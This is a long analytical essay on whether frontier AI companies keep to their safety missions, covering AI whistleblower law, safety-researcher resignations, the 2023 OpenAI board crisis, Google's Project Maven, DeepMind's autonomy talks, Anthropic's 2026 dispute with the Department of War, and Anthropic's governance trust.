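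Congress had not passed the federal bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it. In June 2026, its main sponsors had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Staff at listed companies may have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their report concerns securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Since November 2026, that could include an Anthropic employee who reports that the company misled investors about a safety test, but not one who reports only that the test was poor.

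The federal bill would give an employee who suffered retaliation her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response to the danger and calling it appropriate. The bill doesn't explicitly protect people who refuse an unlawful order. It also doesn't clearly cover researchers at outside organisations that test models, or anyone who goes public after other channels fail.

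It also doesn't mention equity. Suppose a company fires a researcher for reporting a danger, and she wins her case a year later. Her salary was $400,000, and she had $2.5 million in unvested shares. Double back pay gives her $800,000, but half of that only replaces the salary she would have earned anyway. Unless the court also compensates her for the shares, or she gets them back with her job, she ends up $2.1 million worse off than if she had not reported the danger.

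Proving the reason for a dismissal is harder still. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her objections were not the reason and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation when a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, and let the company try to prove otherwise. That would help honest whistleblowers, but it would also give employees who expect to be fired for good reason a motive to file a complaint first.

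### Four resignations and three dismissals

Jan Leike was co-leading OpenAI's team on the long-term safety of AI when he resigned in May 2024. Besides complaining about "shiny products", he wrote that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. Altman conceded there was more to do. Within two weeks, Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier AI company.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly left within a week. Sharma wrote in an open letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was at Anthropic to let values govern actions. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.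 About two weeks later, the company dropped its general commitment to pause. Sharma's letter named no decision that he thought wrong, so it does not establish a connection between the two events.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than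 I disagree with him".

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, which is strong evidence that he was sincere. His resignation is weaker evidence about the company, because he had worked there for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He knows the technology, but his fear that pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later was a prediction. Hubinger's reply shows that a serving employee could publicly call his company unprepared, but not that he could have criticised a particular launch, since he was agreeing with something close to his chief executive's own opinion.

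David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI finds problems by releasing systems and then fixes them, which guarantees regular failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He thought such work needed layered precautions like those at a nuclear plant. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

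爱范儿 reports that some readers wanted everyone who resigns for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would be useful to know, but a person's claims aren't false just because his wealth lets him speak freely. Outsiders can check Robinson's claim about OpenAI's methods against the company's record of incidents.

Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that they had broken its policies and "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It did not say what they had shared or with whom.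 The early coverage reviewed in *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) contained no statement from the researchers.

Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, pointed out that how to judge the dismissals depends on what kind of information the researchers passed on. Almost any company would have dismissed them for sharing technical secrets that could help someone copy a model, but if they shared evidence that a safety test had failed, the dismissals would deter the people the right-to-warn letter was meant to protect. OpenAI could have described the type of information without revealing the information itself. Until it does, its remaining safety staff have to guess what is forbidden, and cautious people will assume that the ban is broad.

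### Reading departures as evidence

At the young technology companies in the Stanford study, an average of 13% of employees left each year. At that rate, a company with 200 safety staff would lose 26 of them a year. A journalist could therefore report a safety researcher's departure every two weeks even if nothing were wrong at the company.

The departure rate in the safety teams is most useful when compared with the rate in the rest of the company. If 30 of the 200 safety staff leave, their rate is 15%. If 15% of other employees also leave, the safety teams' rate is not unusual, and the company may just pay badly. If only 5% of other employees leave, safety staff are leaving three times as fast. Rates for small teams need more caution, because a team of 20 with a normal turnover of 13% will lose five or more people in about one year out of nine by chance alone.

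Even if safety researchers do leave at a higher rate than other staff, the reason may be ordinary. They may have more offers from universities or governments, or one large group of them may have reached a vesting date. A fair comparison would match people by length of service and separate resignations from dismissals, which outsiders can't currently do properly. A company that wanted to be believed could publish the figures each year and pay someone independent to ask departing employees why they left.

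The number of public protests is a worse measure because, like the error counts that misled Edmondson at first, it depends partly on how freely people speak. Former OpenAI employees could speak much more freely after the company withdrew its exit terms in 2024, so public criticism would probably have increased even if the company had not changed. If nobody resigns in protest, the company may have no problems, or its critics may be staying until their shares vest or because their visas depend on their jobs. Other critics have stopped arguing but stayed. The four who described their reasons are a tiny and unusual sample, since most people who leave a job don't explain why in public.

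### Whether to stay or leave

Critics of protest resignations argue that they remove the people the mission needs most. For example, four members of a seven-person committee that approves launches by majority vote might want stricter tests. If one of the four resigns in protest and the company replaces her with someone who thinks the tests are fine, the committee will have a four-to-three majority against stricter tests. The model of motivated employees described earlier implies that the same can happen across a whole company, which can recover from losing its believers by hiring people who like its new direction.

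The opposite argument is that staff have influence only because they might leave. The committee member's colleagues may have listened to her for years because they didn't want to lose her. If they know she will never resign, they can outvote her whenever it is convenient. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Researchers who are hard to replace seem to have kept that power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), drawing on Axios, describes researchers pushing executives towards stronger safety measures while still working for them.

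Staff can also have influence without threatening to resign. A head of safety has it if a launch requires her signature, and so does an employee with good evidence and a legal right to take it to a regulator. Threatening to resign mostly helps people whom rivals badly want to hire. Someone who writes excellent safety reports may be just as important to the mission but much easier to replace.

The events that followed Coxon's departure are the best evidence that leaving can do more than remove one employee. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. Coxon's departure was not the only cause, because AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer and both companies were already under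 pressure. Congress passed no binding safeguards in response to the same events. Coxon was also only four months into his job, so he had little influence inside Anthropic to lose. Robinson had more, and he wondered in his essay whether he should have stayed and fought. He thought that he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider large changes, let alone make them.

A resignation usually comes too late to change the decision that provoked it, but a threat to resign can come before the decision is made. Senior safety staff could each write down, while nothing is at stake, what would make them resign, and give the list to the board. If six of them name the same limit, directors will know before a launch that crossing it could lose the company all six, and the six will find it harder to persuade themselves later that they had set the limit somewhere else. The company can make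 the threat more credible by letting people who leave over safety keep the shares they would have earned in the next few months. That would have spared Coxon his loss. It would also make leaving easier for people with no objection at all, so the board would have to decide whose reasons qualify.

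## What happened when the mission became expensive

OpenAI's directors had no such list when they dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the chief scientist, testified two years later that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. By the following Monday, nearly all of them were threatening to leave.

### OpenAI, November 2023

The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff, and four of its six directors voted to remove Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes their explanation that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors gave no examples, even to the staff.

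Early on 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman to lead a new research team. Employees then wrote to the board that they might move to Microsoft too unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and now regretted it. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* their replacements came mostly from the top ranks of government and the technology industry.

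The staff had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares at nearly three times their price earlier that year, and investors were unlikely to pay that for a company without its chief executive or most of its researchers.

On one reading, the staff were defending the mission as they understood it. Their letter accused the directors of undermining "our mission and company". It also complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever's testimony broadly confirms that one director, Helen Toner, took that position. She had a point, because the mission was for AGI to benefit humanity, and AGI might do that without OpenAI. But an employee who thought OpenAI was more careful than its rivals would have heard a director proposing to hand the technology to those rivals, for reasons she wouldn't disclose.

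On the other reading, they were defending their shares and a leader they liked. The letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everybody, and a senior Microsoft executive said publicly that it would match their pay. People risk little by threatening to leave when they have another job waiting, so the threat is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice. That December, Business Insider reported that many employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

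The number of signatures can't show whether employees were motivated by the mission or by their shares. If 90% of a staff devoted to the mission would have signed, and 95% of a staff devoted to their shares would have, then the fact that more than 90% signed barely favours either explanation. Comparing the signing rates of employees who owned few shares and those who owned many would help, but nobody has published that comparison.

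Their choice of destination is more informative, because Microsoft is a conventional listed company where no nonprofit board would have overseen them. The founders had put a nonprofit in control to protect the mission from commercial pressure. Even if the threat was partly a bluff, the staff who made it were willing to break that control and evidently didn't regard it as an essential part of the mission.

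It is also unclear how much the dismissal had to do with the mission. An independent review commissioned by the new board found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused it, as Stokel-Walker notes. But one former director said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Toner later said on a podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described sending the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

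If these accusations were accurate, the board's distrust was also a safety concern, because a board that can't believe its chief executive can't tell whether the company is keeping to its mission. But the employees had seen none of this evidence. They met their chief executive every week, while most of them had never spoken to the directors, who were asking for their trust without offering an argument. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't make 770 employees keep working, and it hadn't tried to win them over beforehand.

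### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Five years earlier, a much smaller share of Google's staff had persuaded the company not to renew a military contract. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Most employees learned about it from colleagues and the press early in 2018. More than 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract expire in 2019. Google published its AI Principles a week later.

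Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. The Intercept, a news site, obtained internal emails in which executives hoped such work would grow to $250 million a year. Alphabet's revenue in 2018 was about $137 billion, so even $250 million was less than 0.2% of it. The company had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than 5% signed.

The law played almost no part in this. Nothing in Google's charter ruled out military work, and no shareholder could realistically have sued over the loss of one small contract. The staff succeeded because Google was competing for AI researchers, many of whom disliked the project, and because giving it up cost Google little money. Some managers may also have agreed with the protesters.

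Later protests went badly. In April 2024 employees occupied offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shared with Amazon. Google fired about 50 people, saying they had disrupted work. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, took the less disruptive step of writing a letter that asked the company to end its military contracts. Three months later, TIME reported that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

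About the same proportion of staff had objected in 2018, and they got their way. By 2024 the military market was larger, Google had laid off thousands of people, and its leaders had had six years to decide what they would tolerate. Any of these could explain the different outcome. Whichever mattered most, winning the dispute over Maven had not given the staff lasting power to win the next one.

### DeepMind's attempt at autonomy, 2014–2021

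When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, they tried to get more durable protection for its mission. They asked Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board to oversee their technology and keep the technology out of military use. Google never published the names of the board's members, and journalists later reported that the board had met once, in 2015.

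The founders then spent years negotiating for legal autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their ideas included a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. A panel made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

If Google had agreed, it would have given up the right to direct a laboratory it had spent heavily on, which few companies would do. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have threatened to resign. Their departure would have hurt Google badly, but they would have left behind their colleagues, their models and computing power that only a handful of companies could provide, and Hassabis stayed.

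He may have been right that he could do more for the mission inside Google than outside it. But as a way to protect the mission, the arrangement failed at nearly every point. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the ethics board was working because they didn't know who was on it, and DeepMind's staff couldn't make Google convene it. The founders had the most influence before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell, but they didn't start their long negotiation over autonomy until Google already owned the shares.

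### Anthropic and the Department of War, 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the American government is the best documented of these cases, thanks to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

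That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

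On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On the 26th Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

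President Trump responded the next afternoon, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater".

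Some of OpenAI's employees took Anthropic's side. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told the court in California that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities in a parallel case in Washington. This took some courage, because they were publicly opposing a government that their employers wanted as a customer. They also had a stake in the outcome, because the government could treat their companies the same way.

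The courts have disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. As evidence, she cited a senior official's email to Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

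Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which a different court had to review. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

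*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product, as Anthropic did. Voters can't remove Anthropic's founders the way they can remove a government that misuses surveillance. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason for telling military contractors to stop using Claude in their civilian work.

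Anthropic refused mainly because of its culture. No law required it to refuse, although its directors' duty to consider the public benefit allowed them to. The court's account of the facts mentions no staff petition, so the leaders seem to have acted without the kind of pressure that influenced Google in 2018. They may have known how employees would react if they gave in, since many had joined because Anthropic claimed to have limits. Anthropic did give up another limit at almost the same time, when it withdrew its general commitment to pause dangerous models.

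### Whether refusing cost Anthropic anything

A sceptic could argue that the refusal cost Anthropic little. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the company's annualised sales of about $14 billion in February. Annualised sales had reached $47 billion by the time Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The public filing in October showed sales growing rapidly (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026)). The refusal probably won some customers too, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States the weekend after the dispute became public.

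But the dispute may still have reduced Anthropic's sales, even though they grew. If sales would have reached $50 billion without it, Anthropic lost $3 billion a year, and that loss would be hidden in a figure that had more than tripled. The company told the court that it feared losing "multiple billions" in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to another model for its work with a federal agency.

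Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate the damage in court, where it needed to show harm. But it also warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" in its prospectus, where it had a reason to make the damage sound small (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). In April, however, the appeals court described the risk as "relatively contained". Anthropic most likely lost a substantial amount of business, but not enough to slow its growth noticeably.

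Anthropic's expectations on 26 February are better evidence of its conviction than what happened later. Hegseth had told Amodei two days earlier that a refusal would cost far more than one contract. If Amodei thought there was a 50% chance of losing $3 billion in sales, he was accepting an expected loss of $1.5 billion, about a tenth of the company's annual sales at the time. He couldn't have known that Judge Lin would suspend most of the measures within a month. The injunction made it less expensive to keep to the mission, but companies rarely consider this kind of legal protection when they design their charters.

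The hostility also continued. In June the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The restrictions may have been unrelated to the earlier quarrel, but a company that has angered a government can't be sure of that, and neither can its customers.

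### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had held back a model by its own choice two months earlier. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Criminals could have used it to break into computer systems, so Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic also briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model while the government was still defending its blacklisting of Anthropic.

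No law required Anthropic to restrict the model, and its own scaling policy no longer contained a general commitment to pause. The decision is therefore a fair example of a company taking a precaution because its leaders wanted to. Every week without a general release cost Anthropic sales and gave rivals time to catch up.

Anthropic may have lost little revenue by holding Mythos back, however. Particle News reports that demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. If its computers were already busy, selling Mythos widely would mostly have displaced sales of its other models. The announcement was also excellent advertising, because large companies everywhere learned from it that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell. Ten days later, Amodei was at the White House for talks that the court record describes as "productive and constructive".

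Giving defenders a head start still seems sensible, whatever Anthropic's motives were. But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, so the release of Mythos is weaker evidence of Anthropic's convictions than its refusal in February. The decision would have been stronger evidence if Anthropic had had idle computers and a rival had been about to sell an equally capable model to everybody.

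### Comparing the cases

| Case | What was at stake | What culture did | What law did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | $9 million, perhaps $250 million a year later | Fewer than 5% of staff changed the managers' minds | Almost nothing | Google let the contract lapse |
| DeepMind's autonomy, 2014–2021 | Google's control of an expensive laboratory | The founders negotiated but stayed | Ownership let Google refuse | DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary |
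| OpenAI, November 2023 | A share sale at over $80 billion, and possibly the company | Staff united behind Altman | The board could dismiss him but could not keep the staff | Altman returned within five days |
| Anthropic and the Department of War, 2026 | Up to $200 million directly, and possibly billions in other sales | Leaders kept two limits | One court struck down the penalties and another upheld a designation | The Pentagon moved most of its work elsewhere |
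| Release of Mythos, 2026 | Some weeks of sales, and up to $100 million in free use | Leaders restricted access | Nothing | About 50 organisations got the model first |

Five cases are too few to estimate how often companies keep to their missions, and these five are famous partly because something dramatic happened. When a manager quietly drops a safety test to please a customer, there is no court record of it. Companies also choose what to announce. Suppose two companies each face 20 choices in which serving the mission is expensive. One serves its mission in five and publicises all five, while the other serves its mission in 15 but publicises only five. An outsider would read five admirable stories about each company and couldn't tell that the second had kept to its mission three times as often.

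The cases are more useful for ruling out general claims. OpenAI's case refutes the belief that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can always use it. DeepMind's shows that a promise made when a company is sold can go unfulfilled even if the founders stay and keep asking. Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with the cynical view that an AI company will always give in when a powerful customer threatens it.

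The table may also be some evidence that culture works when little money is at stake, as at Google in 2018. That would fit the theory that a norm survives small temptations and fails under large ones, but the evidence is mainly Google's behaviour before and after 2018. But Anthropic's leaders kept their two limits against a much larger threat. They had more control over their company than Google's protesters did, and a reputation for caution that was worth more to them. With so few cases, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

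### Telling conviction from good publicity

Amodei's private emails are the best evidence so far that Anthropic meant what it said. He and the department began exchanging them on 4 December 2025, when neither side could be sure that a judge would ever read them. News reports about the dispute didn't appear until January. On 15 January he sent a detailed explanation of the proposed limits, which he based on how the models behaved and not on any wish to supervise military operations. A company that wanted only publicity might have given way in private or started a public dispute much sooner.

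According to the same record, however, Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the department telephoned for permission. He presented this as an attempt to control military operations. If his account is right, the limits were also less absolute than Anthropic's public statements made them sound. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or technically prevent a forbidden use, so it was defending only contract terms. Those terms could still matter, because an officer told to break them could have cited them, but Anthropic would have struggled to discover a breach.

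Estimates written before a decision would be stronger evidence than emails. If Anthropic's board papers from February forecast a $3 billion loss and the directors still refused, they were acting on conviction, but if the papers forecast a rush of new customers, the refusal was at least partly good business. For Mythos, an internal estimate of lost sales, dated before the announcement, would settle most of the argument about how much the decision cost Anthropic.

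It would also help to see a company make an unpopular sacrifice, because few people would do that for the publicity. Most Americans dislike the idea of a computer spying on them, so a company that refuses to help with that gains admirers as well as enemies. A company that delayed a model its customers loved, over a danger too technical to explain in a headline, would get complaints and no praise.

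Such decisions are the least likely to become public, so somebody would have to look for them. An independent reviewer could choose 20 at random from a complete list of a company's launches and large contracts in the past year, and read what the staff wrote before each decision. She would count how often safety and revenue conflicted, and which the company chose. If it chose safety in eight of ten conflicts that nobody outside had heard of, the public would have good reason to believe the company about the ones it advertised.

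## Deciding what to leave to culture and what to put into law

For every safeguard, a company with a mission must decide, in some form, whether to keep it voluntary or make it legally binding. For example, no law requires a company to let an independent reviewer read 20 of its past decisions. The company could invite her, but it could then stop inviting her after an awkward report. Or it could write her access into a charter or contract that somebody else can enforce.

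### The case for informal safeguards

An informal safeguard can cover choices that nobody planned for, as Kreps argued. But people who want to launch a model can also interpret the company's principles to suit themselves, and a new situation makes this easier. A written rule can at least settle in advance who decides.

Both informal and legal safeguards can work before any harm occurs. An engineer can mention a bad result within an hour of seeing it, while a court may not hear about the company's decision for years. But if a charter requires the head of safety to sign before each launch, her refusal stops the launch just as early, even if nobody else is willing to object.

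Informal means are also cheap and easy to set up. Two founders can agree over lunch to delay a launch when in doubt, whereas a special class of shares needs lawyers and may put off investors. But a company can just as easily make a promise it doesn't mean, and a culture can take a lot of time to maintain. Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on it.

The strongest argument for culture is that legal powers are useless unless someone is willing to use them. A trustee who is unwilling to annoy a founder can't protect the mission, whatever the charter allows. But loyal staff can also defeat a legal power, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A company can reduce that risk by making sure, long before a crisis, that its staff know the people who hold the power and why they hold it.

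### The case against relying on them

Managers can drop an informal safeguard without anyone outside noticing. Suppose the head of safety has always spoken first at launch meetings, and the chief executive starts scheduling those meetings for days when she is away. No document has to change, whereas changing a charter takes a vote and a filing with the state. A company can make its informal promises more visible by logging every change to them, as Anthropic does with its scaling policy, but it can stop keeping the log.

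Informal safeguards also depend on a few people, as legal ones do. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". But a charter provides for replacing a trustee who leaves, while nobody appoints a successor to the senior researcher whom everyone used to consult before a launch.

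The hardest objection to relying on culture is that it gives outsiders nothing to enforce. Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt don't work at the company or own its shares. Customers, applicants and journalists can punish a breach they hear about, and a company that depends on its reputation will try to avoid that. But they can't make the company hand over the test results that would reveal the breach, while a court or regulator sometimes can.

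Culture and law protect the mission best when they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose staff catch 80% of breaches, and an outside body with its own access to the company would catch half of the rest, so 10% would get through. If the outside body knew only what managers told it, it would probably miss everything the staff missed, and 20% would get through.

### Control that no charter grants

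Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) develops the argument about money and talent discussed earlier. It examines companies that give formal power to "Alignment Stewards", Weiss's term for outsiders with no financial stake. Weiss thinks the designers of these companies have overlooked informal control and competence.

To show how informal control works, Weiss imagines a startup under a perfect guardian, who wants only what is best for society. The company is almost out of cash. Adding a safety feature to its first product would make the product worth 10 more to society but slightly less profitable. Its investor threatens to cut off funding unless it launches immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, society neither gains nor loses.

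| Product's value to society without the feature | With the feature | What the guardian does under the threat | What the threat costs society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Lets the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Launches without the feature | 10 |

The guardian gives in only in the last case, which is also where society loses most. He does so because a product worth 5 is better than no product, not because he is corrupt or weak. Weiss concludes that only a guardian who put minimising risk above everything else could fully resist such pressure, and that such a person would do harm by blocking useful products.

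That conclusion seems too strong, because closing the company would hurt the investor too. If the investor expects the guardian to close the company rather than launch without the feature, the investor is better off paying for the feature and accepting a slightly smaller profit. A guardian with a reputation for refusing may therefore never have to refuse. The guardian and the company must earn that reputation through their past behavior, because no charter can supply it, and earning it may mean abandoning a good product at least once.

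The investor's threat also works only on a company short of money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before its share sale, so no investor could force a launch by withholding funds. Its cloud suppliers and best researchers have more influence. Weiss recommends asking whom the company most needs in order to survive. The answer is a better guide to who controls the company than a list of its directors.

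Competence is the other problem. Weiss separates technical skill, the ability to understand what a system might do, from policy skill, the ability to understand how it might affect society. Anyone can see that losing control of an AI that aims nuclear missiles would be a disaster, so the hard part is technical. An AI that picks songs may be technically simple, but seeing whether it narrows people's tastes or reinforces prejudice takes policy skill.

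Founders usually know far more about their technology than any outside director, because they have worked on the same problem for years. A director may distrust them and block a harmless product, or trust them too much and approve whatever they recommend. Weiss therefore thinks that profit-seeking founders could sometimes protect the public better than outsiders with no financial stake.

This argument is most convincing for a young company whose product exists mainly in the founders' heads. At a frontier AI company, the guardians could hire their own researchers, and many of the questions they face aren't very technical. A director can ask whether a safety test was still running on launch day without knowing as much about neural networks as a founder does.

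### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divided formal power between its founders and outside guardians. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
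| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' share determines who fills the other three seats. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. The fifth trustee seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, a milder version of Weiss's concern about competence.

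The trustees' independence also depends partly on character. Founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been excellent in both roles, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives, even if he owns no shares.

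*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus, reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous launch, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. Frazier had seen nothing that explicitly requires managers to leave such decisions to the board. A launch can take place in an afternoon, so the trustees could stop one this way only if somebody warned them early.

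The trust can also lose its majority through a vacancy, without anyone having to break a rule. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong writer loops, examines the company's certificate of incorporation from shortly before the prospectus. A director chosen by the trust had resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for about five months the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

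Outsiders know less about who can override the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the certificate, which allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, then staff opinion is the final check on it, and the legal structure depends on culture.

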